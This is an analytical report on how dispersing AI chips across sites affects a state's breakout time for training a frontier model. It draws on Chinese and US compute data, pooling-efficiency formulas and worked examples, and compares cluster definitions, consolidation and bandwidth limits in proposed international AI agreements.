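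China is also building larger sites. Epoch AI projects that Ulanqab will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2027. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek intends to use them to serve users and has no current plans to train on them, but a state could redirect the chips to training.

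### Gaps in the Chinese data

In September 2026, only three of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*. Those three sites have at most 13 percent of the chips in China, whereas the database covers 46 percent of chips worldwide. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Chinese sites are hard to count, according to Pilz and colleagues, because announcements often leave out the type and number of chips or give the number of server racks instead. Some computing zones report one total for several campuses, so the largest campus's share can't be calculated. Pilz's team located only 8,000 of the 310,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that ByteDance reportedly had. Even where researchers have data on individual sites, they may not release all of it. In *GPU clusters*, Epoch AI publishes Chinese entries without names and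 rounds their values to one significant figure.

Official totals are hard to compare. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Strider and SCSP, 2025) cites a national goal of 105 exaflops of AI computing power for 2025 (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second). *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives a target of 300 exaflops for the same year at 32-bit precision. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China had reached 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision by June 2025. That would be equivalent to about 790,000 H100s, but the total doesn't show how much of this capacity is in clusters suitable for training.

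### A mixed stock

ChinaTalk's estimates also show how many kinds of chip China has. The table leaves out chips rented abroad.

| Chips in China | Number of chips | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 27% |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips, mostly H100, H200 and B200 | Uncertain | 452,000 | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 12% |
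| Nine other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 | 11% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 11% |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 6% |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 | 6% |
| AMD chips | 36,000 | 22,000 | 1% |

Each chip type makes up less than a third of the total. Training on different chips together is harder, and some chips need a lot of networking for the computing power they provide. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, so it has only 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, though it has plenty of memory bandwidth. The Zhangbei site's 32,000 H100-equivalents would be about 214,000 H20s, and a full training network would have to connect all of them.

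The smuggled chips are the least certain part of the stock. ChinaTalk estimates them at 194,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, and it is unclear how many work in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them.

China has nonetheless built large clusters of domestic chips. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

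### Small centers and East Data West Computing

China also has many smaller AI data centers. Hanso counts 60 "intelligent computing centers" in 2023, along with 633 large general-purpose data centers and 14 national supercomputing centers. By 2025, more than 30 cities were building AI centers, according to Tao, and the central government had endorsed building ahead of demand. Tao adds that many sites in western China are unsuitable for AI. Tom's Hardware reports that construction continued even as demand for AI computing slowed.

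The idle share of this capacity is poorly documented. About 76 percent of server racks in the Horinger area are occupied, but occupancy is only a rough guide to use because an occupied rack may contain idle chips.

A state in a hurry could use idle chips without cutting off any users. But a small center adds little to a frontier run. A center with 1,000 Ascend 910Bs has the computing power of about 340 H100s, so a hundred such centers would have less than half the computing power of Horinger. A state could therefore leave out most small centers, unless they held a large part of its total stock. For the centers it included, Pilz and colleagues estimate that upgrading an inadequate network would cost 10 to 20 percent as much as the whole system.

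East Data West Computing, a national program launched in 2021, tries to organize this construction. It steers data centers toward inland regions with cheap land and power, and connects them to the coastal cities that produce most of the data. Zhangbei is one of its locations. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes others, including Shaoguan (meant to serve the Pearl River Delta), Wuhu (meant to serve the Yangtze River Delta), and remote Qingyang in Gansu province. The program spreads data centers across the country but clusters them within each region, and these clusters could help a state that wanted to pool nearby sites first.

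### Scheduling is different from pooling

China is also building a national computing network to make better use of these centers. China Daily (2026) describes it as a system for large-scale scheduling that helps match each computing task to "the most suitable lane". Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a test platform that monitors and schedules computing resources.

A scheduler sends each job to a single site with free chips. With ten sites of 2,000 chips each, it could keep all 20,000 chips busy, but no job could use more than 2,000. High utilization across a national network therefore does not show that the country can train one large model on it.

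A scheduler could still help a state break out by moving ordinary jobs to small sites, which would free the largest ones for training. It could also assign work that needs little communication, such as generating synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning. And it would give the government an up-to-date inventory of chips held by many owners.

### The 2,000 km test

In December 2025, China put into service a research network called the China Environment for Network Innovation (CENI), also known as the Future Network Test Facility. Gizmodo (2025), citing the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, reported that the network connected 40 cities with 55,000 km of optical links and could make computing centers spread across about 2,000 km work as one.

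The project's leaders claim that pooling chips across the network achieves 98 percent of a single data center's efficiency, with each training step taking about 16 seconds for very large models, according to Particle.news' *China Activates Nationwide AI Network Linking 40 Cities at Near Single-Center Efficiency*. Aliyeva (2025), in *China unveils largest AI supercomputer*, repeats the 98 percent figure and mentions models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

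In the best-documented measurement, the network carried 72 terabytes of data from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). That is an average of 100 Gbit/s, the capacity of one ordinary long-distance channel. The article says the same transfer would take 699 days over the traditional internet, but this assumes a connection of less than 10 Mbit/s, slower than many homes have.

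An efficiency of 98 percent is plausible, since Nvidia reached about 96 percent across 1,000 km. The gradient of a dense model with 300 billion parameters is 600 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry. Sending it during the backward pass of a 16-second step would require about 0.45 Tbit/s, or two 400 Gbit/s wavelengths. The signal delay for a 2,000 km round trip would add only about 0.02 seconds. But at the file transfer's 100 Gbit/s, each exchange would take 48 seconds, so a test with a model of this size must have used more bandwidth or sent less data.

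The 98 percent figure is weak evidence about frontier training without the number of chips and sites, because a few hundred chips at each end would need far less bandwidth than 50,000. The network's reliability may be more useful to a state than that figure, because lost packets can slow training over long distances much more than delay alone. The network's chief scientist, Liu Yunjie, reported zero packet loss and delay variations under 20 microseconds in an earlier test across 13 provinces, according to All About Industries' *China tests CENI, its new data highway*.

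CENI is also a shared testbed for universities, research institutes and companies. It connects 40 cities, but some data centers in those cities may not have a fast link to the network, so the 40 cities are not equivalent to 40 pooled sites.

### Divided ownership

Chips that are close together can still be hard to combine if rival companies own them. The five largest US sites have five different owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Governments own comparatively little. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

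The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from several cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. A government that wanted to use these chips would need the owner's operators to run the hardware and, in many cases, the tenant's engineers to train the model. It would also have to remove other tenants. A state with emergency powers could order all of them to cooperate, but their software and networks might still be incompatible.

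China faces a similar problem. Its three documented sites appear to belong to ByteDance, Huawei and Alibaba, which compete with one another in AI. Epoch AI groups chips sold to Chinese companies in a single category but warns that this doesn't mean the government owns them. The Chinese government has more influence over its companies than most governments do, so it might find it easier to assign one to lead the run.

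Chips abroad are much less useful for a breakout. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), which is more than a third of its total for China. Many of these chips are in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026).

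ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use these overseas chips for large-scale training, because of latency. That seems too pessimistic, since each foreign site could train by itself, and sites that exchange gradients once per step can tolerate long delays. A bigger obstacle is that the host country or the chips' owner could cut off access as soon as China broke an agreement. For estimating China's breakout time, the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside the country are therefore a better basis than the full 2.8 million.

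## Calculating the breakout time lost to dispersal

Suppose a state has one million H100-equivalents spread across ten sites and wants to do a training run that would take 99 days in one cluster. Pooling the chips would add between about five days and three months, depending mainly on pooling efficiency. Training only at the largest site would add more than seven months if that site had 30 percent of the chips.

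### The formula

time lost = D + T × (1/e − 1)

D is the delay before the run starts, T is the length of the run in one cluster, and e is the pooling efficiency. The pooled run takes T/e, so the slowdown is T/e − T.

D includes only delays that dispersal causes. A state with one large cluster would also have to prepare training text and test its software, so D excludes the time those tasks take. It also excludes time spent on work that the state finished before it broke the limit.

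The pooling efficiency has three parts:

e = share of chips used × share of time spent computing × learning per operation

*Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* gives the usual formula for the second part, which is computing time divided by the sum of computing and communication time. The third part compares how much the model improves in a pooled run and in a single cluster for the same amount of computation. If a pooled run needs 1.25 times as many operations as a single cluster to produce an equally good model, its learning per operation is 0.8 times the single cluster's. If its chips also spend 5 percent of their time waiting, e is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

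### A million chips at ten sites

The target in this example is 3 × 10^27 FLOP, about six times as much compute as Grok 4's training run. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt site could do a run of this size. At 35 percent of peak speed, the time in one cluster is:

T = 3 × 10^27 ÷ (10^6 × 10^15 × 0.35) = 8.6 million seconds, or about 99 days

The table assumes that the run starts at once (D = 0).

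| How the state trains | Assumed e | Length of run | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 1 | 99 days | None |
| Ten sites, synchronous training over ample fiber | 0.95 | 104 days | 5 days |
| Ten sites, low-communication training | 0.85 | 116 days | 17 days |
| Ten sites, poor links or poor software | 0.5 | 198 days | 99 days |
| Largest site only, with 30% of the chips | 0.3 | 330 days | 231 days |

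The 35 percent utilization is also an assumption. Epoch AI has seen 17 to 55 percent in notable training runs, which would make T anywhere from 204 to 63 days. The time lost would change in proportion to T, so the 17 days in the third row could be anywhere from 36 to 11.

The 30 percent share is high for a single site, since the largest known sites in the United States and China have only about 3 to 7 percent of their country's chips. A site with 7 percent would need almost four years.

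*AI Breakout Time* (2026), the proposal that adapts the Iranian model to AI, calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years. A loss of 17 days is about 2 percent of two years, and 99 days is about 14 percent. The slowdown alone would add a year only if e were as low as 0.21.

### Evidence for the three efficiencies

Nobody has published a measurement with a million chips at ten sites, so all three pooling efficiencies are extrapolations.

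**Ample fiber (0.95).** Nvidia's test between two sites 1,000 km apart reached 96 percent of single-site speed, and Epoch AI designed its 23-site network for 95 percent. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, 200 km of fiber reduced efficiency to 93 percent, and packet loss reduced it to 77 percent. At 77 percent, the state would lose about 30 days, so its links would need to be reliable as well as fast.

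A dense model would need only a modest amount of fiber, one to seven pairs per link. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with 3 × 10^27 FLOP would have 5 trillion parameters and train on 100 trillion tokens. With batches of 100 million tokens, each step would take 8.6 seconds. The gradient is 10 TB, and a ring of ten sites that sends data both ways would put 9 TB on each link in each direction. That takes about 13 Tbit/s if the exchange fills the whole backward pass, or about 170 Tbit/s if it starts only after the chips finish computing and may add no more than 5 percent to the step time. A mixture-of-experts model could need many times more fiber.

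The 0.85 for **low-communication training** multiplies the share of time that chips spend computing, 94.5 percent as in the Covenant-72B run, by an assumed 0.9 for learning per operation. The 0.9 is much less certain. The closest measurement is a 10-billion-parameter test by Charles and colleagues, in which using four copies was like having about 6 percent fewer chips. The worked case has ten copies and a model 500 times larger.

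Charles and colleagues fitted two kinds of formula to their results, and these disagree about what happens at that size. One formula covers all numbers of copies at once:

loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Training with ten copies of the model raises the loss by 2.7 percent. Making up for this takes a model 31 percent larger, trained on 31 percent more text, which requires about 1.7 times as much compute. Epoch AI calculates a slightly smaller penalty from the same study, about 1.6 times as much compute for ten copies. The state would then lose 65 to 81 days instead of 17.

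The other approach fits a separate curve for each number of copies. The curve for eight copies falls faster than the one for ordinary data parallelism and crosses it at about 10 billion parameters. At 5 trillion parameters it predicts a loss 4 percent lower than data parallelism, which would mean no penalty. That is hard to believe, because the similar curve for four copies already predicted too low a loss at 10 billion parameters.

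Newer experiments also show a penalty. In the main test in *AutoLoCo* (2026), synchronous training reached a loss of 2.723, compared with 2.802 for DiLoCo and 2.784 for a version that adjusts how often the copies synchronize. If loss converts to compute as in Charles and colleagues' experiments, DiLoCo would need about 1.8 times as much compute to match synchronous training. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* found that every low-communication method it tested got worse as the number of workers rose from 1 to 128. But the paper's own method, IsoLoCo, reached a 1.2 percent lower loss than DiLoCo with eight workers and a billion parameters. By the same conversion, DiLoCo would need about 28 percent more compute to match it.

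An efficiency of 0.85 therefore seems achievable if the penalty keeps shrinking as models grow. A cautious planner would use about 0.6.

**Poor links or software (0.5).** Waiting for communication can by itself halve the speed of a run. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, chips using ordinary DiLoCo spent 36–53 percent of the time computing when they synchronized every 100 steps and 74–85 percent when they synchronized every 500, depending on the setup. A version that stops less often for communication raised these figures to 45–82 percent and 92–96 percent.

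The worked case could end up near 0.5 in the same way. Suppose neighboring sites share a single 400 Gbit/s wavelength and exchange a full 16-bit update every 30 steps. They would compute for 257 seconds and then wait 180 seconds for the exchange, which means computing 59 percent of the time. With learning per operation of 0.9, e is 0.53. If the sites kept training during the exchange, they would need only about 280 Gbit/s and could avoid nearly all the waiting. Better software could therefore bring e close to 0.85 without new fiber.

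One site with a slow link doesn't have to slow down the others. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) simulates training a 70-billion-parameter model with one site limited to a fifth of the others' bandwidth. The slow site takes fewer training steps between exchanges, and each site exchanges data with only one or two others at a time. Utilization passed 80 percent once the other sites had roughly 10 to 20 Gbit/s.

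### Waiting for better links

A state with poor links can start at once and finish after T/e_now, or wait D days for better links and finish after D + T/e_later. Waiting pays only if:

D < T × (1/e_now − 1/e_later)

If better links would raise the efficiency to 0.95, a state that can already reach 0.85 should wait no more than about 12 days for them. A state that can reach only 0.5 could wait up to 94 days. Lighting dark fiber between the sites would probably take a determined state one to three months, so only the state at 0.5 could finish sooner by waiting.

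There is usually a better option, which is to start on the existing links and switch when the new ones are ready. By day D the run has done D × e_now days' worth of single-cluster training, and the rest goes at the higher efficiency. The total loss is then:

time lost = T × (1/e_later − 1) + D × (1 − e_now/e_later)

The next table assumes that links good enough for an efficiency of 0.95 arrive after 90 days.

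| Efficiency at the start | Never upgrade | Wait idle for 90 days | Start now, upgrade on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 17 days lost | 95 days lost | 15 days lost |
| 0.5 | 99 days lost | 95 days lost | 48 days lost |
| 0.3 (largest site only) | 231 days lost | 95 days lost | 67 days lost |

Waiting idle is never the best choice in the table. It could still make sense if engineers had to shut down the chips to install the equipment, or if the early training went so badly that they had to discard it.

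Google has tested something close to the last row. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on four groups of chips, with twelve more groups available for half of the total computation. The run took 62 percent of the time it would have taken on four groups alone, which is close to the minimum possible, and the model was just as good. With ordinary data parallelism, the same extra chips cut the time only to 80 percent. Adding just one extra group made the data-parallel run 7 percent longer, because it took time to send that group the model and to exchange gradients over longer distances.

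### Moving the chips instead

Trucking all the chips to one site would avoid the pooling penalty, but they would do no training while workers moved and reconnected them. Moving the chips before training would save time only if the move took less time than pooling would lose, which is 5 days at an efficiency of 0.95, 17 at 0.85, or 99 at 0.5. If a state's only alternative were to train at its largest site, the move would save time if it took less than 231 days.

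Transporting the chips is the easiest step. A million H100-equivalents would be about 5,600 racks of Nvidia's GB200 generation, or 125,000 eight-chip H100 servers, and the largest site would already have 30 percent of the chips.

Power is harder to arrange. Judging by the largest US sites, a million H100-equivalents need roughly 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone, and more if the chips are old. Epoch AI reports that US requests to connect loads of over 200 megawatts to the grid take more than 55 months to process. Companies avoid this wait by using their own generators, and a government could also cut off other users. Even so, few places can deliver a gigawatt to a single site at short notice, whereas the chips' current sites already have power.

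Cooling can also be a problem. Meta says its older data centers had no liquid cooling for Nvidia's 72-chip systems, so every two racks of chips needed four racks of cooling equipment beside them.

The closest precedent is Meta's 129,000-chip cluster in five emptied buildings, which took months. A million H100s would be nearly eight times as many chips. Meta was clearing out old servers to make room for new chips and did not have to gather AI chips from other cities. Oladimeji quotes Meta's Yee Jiun Song calling it "extremely expensive" to take down working data centers, because a company wants to keep such costly investments busy. Meta also had to avoid outages that users would notice. A state in a hurry might accept the outages, and it could improvise buildings, as Meta did by putting part of its next cluster in weatherproof tents.

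A state could start training across its scattered sites while it prepared the new one. Suppose the new site takes four months to build and the move takes two weeks. At an efficiency of 0.5, the run would have completed 60 days' worth of single-cluster training by day 120, with 39 days' worth left. Finishing at the scattered sites would take another 78 days. Moving the chips and finishing in one cluster would take 53, saving 25 days. At an efficiency of 0.85, the run would finish before the new site was ready.

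Moving chips from small sites to larger ones may be more practical. If low-communication training loses as much as Epoch AI's trend implies, going from ten sites to five would cut the loss from 65 days to 44. If half the chips had to move and were offline for two weeks, the move would lose the equivalent of about a week of the whole stock's training time.

### Other numbers of sites and other models

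The number of sites matters little with synchronous training, as long as every link is fast enough, but it could matter a great deal with low-communication training. The table applies Epoch AI's trend to the worked case, assuming chips compute 94.5 percent of the time.

| Separate copies | Learning per operation | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 21 days |
| 5 | 0.73 | 44 days |
| 10 | 0.64 | 65 days |
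| 50 | 0.47 | 126 days |

These estimated losses may be too high for a frontier model, because the trend does not account for model size. Fast fiber within each region could also reduce the number of separate copies of the model.

A larger model does not necessarily make chips spend a larger share of their time waiting, because each step also takes longer to compute. Lidin and colleagues report that, with the training method used for Covenant-72B, chips computed 95.7 percent of the time on an 8-billion-parameter model with 15 participants. For Covenant-72B, which was nine times as large and had 20 participants, the figure was 94.5 percent.

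### Smaller and larger targets

The next table keeps the million chips and varies the target.

| Target (FLOP) | One cluster | Lost at e = 0.95 | Lost at e = 0.85 | Lost at e = 0.5 | Lost at largest site only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 48 minutes | 3 minutes | 8 minutes | 48 minutes | Under 2 hours |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 17 days | 1 day | 3 days | 17 days | 39 days |
| 3 × 10^27 | 99 days | 5 days | 17 days | 99 days | 231 days |
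| 2 × 10^28 | 1.8 years | 35 days | 117 days | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |

Epoch AI once expected data movement to make a three-month run at the last target inefficient, even in a single cluster. That limit wouldn't affect this state because it has far too few chips to finish such a run in three months.

A state could also start from a model it already has. If that model saved two-thirds of the computation, T would fall to 33 days and the losses to 2, 6, 33 and 77 days. If all the remaining training was reinforcement learning at an efficiency of 0.91, the highest measured so far, the state would lose only about three days. *AI Breakout Time* therefore proposes destroying the weights (parameters) of the most capable models, so that a dangerous one would take longer to train. The state could still start from the best model whose weights are already public.

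### Engineering trouble and failures

The formula doesn't account for mistakes, and a first attempt at this scale would probably involve many. Meta's published cross-building runs used about 100,000 chips in buildings close together, and Li and colleagues expect to have to revisit many of their settings for longer distances. Google has shown Decoupled DiLoCo matching ordinary training only in models of up to 9 billion parameters.

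The Covenant-72B run shows the kind of trouble to expect. After about 110,000 steps, the loss and other measures largely stopped improving, and the team had to cut the outer optimizer's step size by about a third. It also had to lengthen the training schedule because participation was lower than planned. Both problems were fixable, but a bad setting that ruined ten days of training before anyone noticed would set the state back by that much time.

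A guess of one or two months for such trouble seems reasonable and would raise the loss in the 0.85 case from 17 days to between 47 and 77. Some of these problems would also occur in a single cluster, so they don't count toward D. A state whose companies already train across several sites would have solved many of the problems before breakout.

In Google's simulations, separate groups of chips lost less time to hardware failures than one large group did. Google's rule of thumb is that M groups do about as well by this measure as one group with 1/M as many chips. A pooled run could therefore beat a fully synchronous run in a single building if the method reduced learning only slightly. But the owner of a single cluster could divide it into groups too, so this is not an advantage of dispersal.

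Dispersal also adds failures of its own, such as cut cables. If one of ten equal sites loses its connection for five days and the others continue, the run loses half a day. If all ten have to stop, it loses five days.

### Less compute and faster research

A state may not need 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If a model the size of Grok 4 were dangerous enough, the largest site could train it alone in 55 days, and pooling the chips would save at most 39 days. Dispersal therefore delays a state less as the compute needed for a given capability falls.

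*AI Breakout Time* argues that this could happen quickly, because current models already help researchers develop their successors. It predicts that the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it. Even a modest gain in training efficiency can make up for the time lost to dispersal. If better algorithms made training 20 percent more efficient, the 116-day run at ten sites would take 97 days, slightly less than the original run in one cluster.

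Scattered chips are also well suited to this research, because AI agents that write code and analyze results can run as separate copies at separate sites, and small training experiments fit at one site. A state could use its chips for this research while it waited for better links, so those days would not be entirely wasted.

However, better algorithms would not shorten the time it takes to lay fiber and move racks. If the run in the worked case needed only a tenth as much compute, it would take ten days in one cluster and 20 days at an efficiency of 0.5. Waiting for better links would then save time only if they arrived within about nine days.

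## Network thresholds and chip consolidation in proposed agreements

Rules on AI computing have to say when separate chips count as one cluster. A 2023 US executive order counted only chips in the same data center, so two linked campuses were two clusters no matter how fast the link between them. Later definitions can include linked sites, but a bandwidth threshold alone can't determine whether chips can train together. An agreement also has to choose between gathering chips at a few sites, where inspectors can easily watch them, and leaving them scattered, which makes them slower to pool. A compromise is to gather the chips but remove the fast network between them, though a state could probably rebuild that network within weeks or months.

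### Which chips count as one cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report large computing clusters to the government. The text in the Federal Register (2023) set three conditions, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

- The machines are in a single data center.
- Networking of over 100 Gbit/s connects them "transitively", so if A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the same cluster.
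- Together they can perform 10^20 operations per second.

At 16-bit precision, that speed takes 100,000 H100-equivalents. The order did not specify a precision, and an H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits, so 50,000 might have been enough.

The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, in the Federal Register (2024), raised the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the reference to a single data center. Companies would have had to report every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire within six months. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and another order in the Federal Register (2025) required officials to review all actions taken under the revoked order.

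The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets much lower limits. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. At 8-bit precision, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 Gbit/s is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centers. It adds a second limit of 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that thresholds based only on computing power do not rule out large distributed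 training runs.

Suppose two campuses 1,000 km apart each have 60,000 H100-equivalents. The table counts operations at 16-bit precision and compares a link fast enough for synchronous training with a slow one that would allow only low-communication training.

| Definition | 11 Tbit/s link | 15 Gbit/s link |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Two clusters, neither reportable | Two clusters, neither reportable |
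| Proposed reporting rule | One reportable cluster, if a long-distance link counts as "data center networking" | Two clusters, neither reportable |
| MIRI's draft | One covered cluster | Two covered clusters, or one if they work together |

The executive order also required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, wherever the chips were. The government would therefore have learned about a run that size across the two campuses, but would not have known beforehand what hardware was available for it. Knowing about the hardware matters more for an agreement concerned with breakout time.

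MIRI's network test makes little difference in this example because each campus has 3,750 times as much computing power as the draft's limit. The definition of a cluster matters much more under the higher US threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits. Of the three documented Chinese sites, only Ulanqab exceeds that threshold on its own. Horinger and Zhangbei would count only as part of a larger cluster.

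Low-communication training can work below 25 Gbit/s, so lowering the bandwidth threshold wouldn't fully solve the problem. The draft's clause about chips that work together covers this case, but to apply it, inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as how they are connected.

### Consolidation and dispersal

Scher and colleagues favor consolidation, and their draft agreement gives countries 120 days to bring all covered clusters into declared facilities, which might have to be within 12 hours of an international airport. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners, while smaller groups of chips might have to move. If there were still too many sites to monitor, the agreement's technical body could require further consolidation.

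Continuous inspection requires fewer inspectors when there are fewer sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. At that rate, ten AI sites would need 20 inspectors and 1,000 sites would need 2,000. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so a large number of sites may be manageable, but many of the AI sites would need someone present all the time.

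Consolidation also makes violations easier to recognize. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task of finding undeclared computing into accounting for how known data centers are used and ruling out hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. If all covered clusters must be at declared sites, any covered cluster found elsewhere is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for.

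Consolidation has the disadvantage of leaving the chips in the best arrangement for training. A state that broke the agreement would not need to pool them, so it would avoid the five days to three months that dispersal adds in the worked example of a million chips at ten sites.

Scher and colleagues nevertheless argue that consolidation limits breakout, because other countries can more easily watch a few sites, and attack them in a crisis. MIRI's *Summary* adds that a country would have to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the others could make sure it didn't keep the capacity to develop superintelligence. Removing or disabling chips would be much easier at ten sites than at 1,000, so a government that fears an attack might refuse to consolidate.

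Dispersal helps most when a state breaks the agreement openly. The other parties know at once, and every day the state spends pooling its chips gives them another day to respond. If the state breaks the agreement in secret, dispersal helps only if it delays training by more than it delays discovery. With good links between sites, dispersal might delay training by only 5 to 17 days, and inspectors who visited each of 1,000 sites once a month could easily take that long to notice.

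Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubt that dispersal offers much protection. They expect states to accept a penalty of around 30 percent for splitting up a run, and conclude that even fairly small data centers may need monitoring. Overall, consolidation seems better if inspectors can be on site continuously and other countries are prepared to act on their reports. If those countries won't act, early detection achieves little, and even a short delay from dispersal may be worth having.

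### Declared sites with limited links

Scher and Thiergart propose a middle option of dividing chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links between pods. The pods could still answer users' questions, because text takes up very little data, but they would exchange gradients far too slowly to train a model together.

Their example uses Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s:

1. A pod training synchronously sends and receives about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB/s each way.
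2. A pod serving users handles at most about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less.
3. Low-communication methods might reduce the training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB/s.
4. A limit of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mbit/s, leaves enough bandwidth for the users' text and makes even low-communication training about 100 times too slow.

At that speed, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days. The proposal therefore includes a physical switch that allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position without seeing any code or model weights. Scher and Thiergart think the system could be ready in less than two years.

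The method works less well between whole sites. The table applies their rate for users' text to a site with 50,000 chips, and its training figures come from the trillion-parameter example.

| Traffic each way | Pod of 128 chips | Site of 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Users' text | 0.0007 Gbit/s | 0.27 Gbit/s |
| Low-communication training | 0.1 Gbit/s | 0.8–59 Gbit/s |
| Synchronous training | 1,050 Gbit/s | 2,700 Gbit/s |

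A site with more chips handles more text but still sends only one combined gradient. As sites grow, the bandwidth gap between serving users and low-communication training can therefore shrink from a factor of about 150 to three. A limit on links between large sites would easily prevent synchronous training, but it might not prevent low-communication training without also restricting ordinary services.

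Limits inside the sites would also delay a breakout more. A scattered site with 10,000 well-connected chips can start training immediately. By contrast, 16 H100s take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, a single pod of 128 could reach it in about three months, but would need more than nine years to train a model like Llama 3.1 405B. A state would therefore have to rebuild the network before it could train a frontier model. Wiring 100,000 chips takes 50,000 to 600,000 transceivers and probably a few weeks to a few months. An agreement could lengthen this wait by requiring the state to destroy the removed switches and transceivers or store them abroad.

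If the equipment stayed in the building, the state could reconnect it much sooner. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits would be very easy to reverse, and that limits meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent. One possibility is to make chips that can communicate quickly only within a fixed group. This restriction would be harder to undo, but older chips without it would remain in use for years.

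Bandwidth limits could prevent pods from serving images and video, and very large models may run poorly in small pods. The limits also don't stop chips from generating synthetic data with an existing model. Scher and Thiergart warn that if generating this data became the main part of training, the limits might no longer slow training much.

Another option is to keep the fast links and monitor what they carry. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that intercept data passing between chips so that inspectors can check it against the owner's declared use. Some versions could work with existing chips, but researchers have yet to show that the recorded data can prove a cluster ran only the declared work. Unlike removing the cables, taps would not delay a state that expelled the inspectors.

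### The 2022 limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth

The United States has already tried to limit AI training through bandwidth. In October 2022, it restricted exports to China of chips that both exceeded a performance threshold and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic but had fast links to neighboring chips of only 400 GB/s, down from 900.

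DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of these chips and finished pretraining in less than two months. Scher and colleagues estimate that the run used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times their proposed limit. DeepSeek explains in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that its engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because of the slower links. They used pipeline and expert parallelism instead, and overlapped much of the communication with computation. The 2022 rule also left the speed of the chips' network cards unchanged.

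The limit therefore failed to prevent a large training run. DeepSeek did not publish a comparison with unrestricted H100s, so we don't know how much the limit slowed the run. In October 2023, the US government dropped the bandwidth test and adopted thresholds based on computing power and on performance relative to chip area. These thresholds also covered the H800.

This is good evidence against moderate bandwidth limits that leave other connections alone, but much weaker evidence against the limits Scher and Thiergart propose. Each H800 could send 1.6 Tbit/s to its neighbors, 1.6 million times the limit for a whole pod. Better software can compensate for losing half the bandwidth, but no known method comes close to making up for a millionfold reduction.

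Nvidia built the H800's bandwidth limit into the chip, so a buyer couldn't remove it by changing cables. This was one advantage over limits based on network equipment.

### Counting switches, transceivers and fiber

MIRI's draft already requires countries to list the "associated interconnects" of their covered chips. Without this information, an inspector who counted 100,000 chips at a site could not tell whether they were ready to train a model together or months from being ready.

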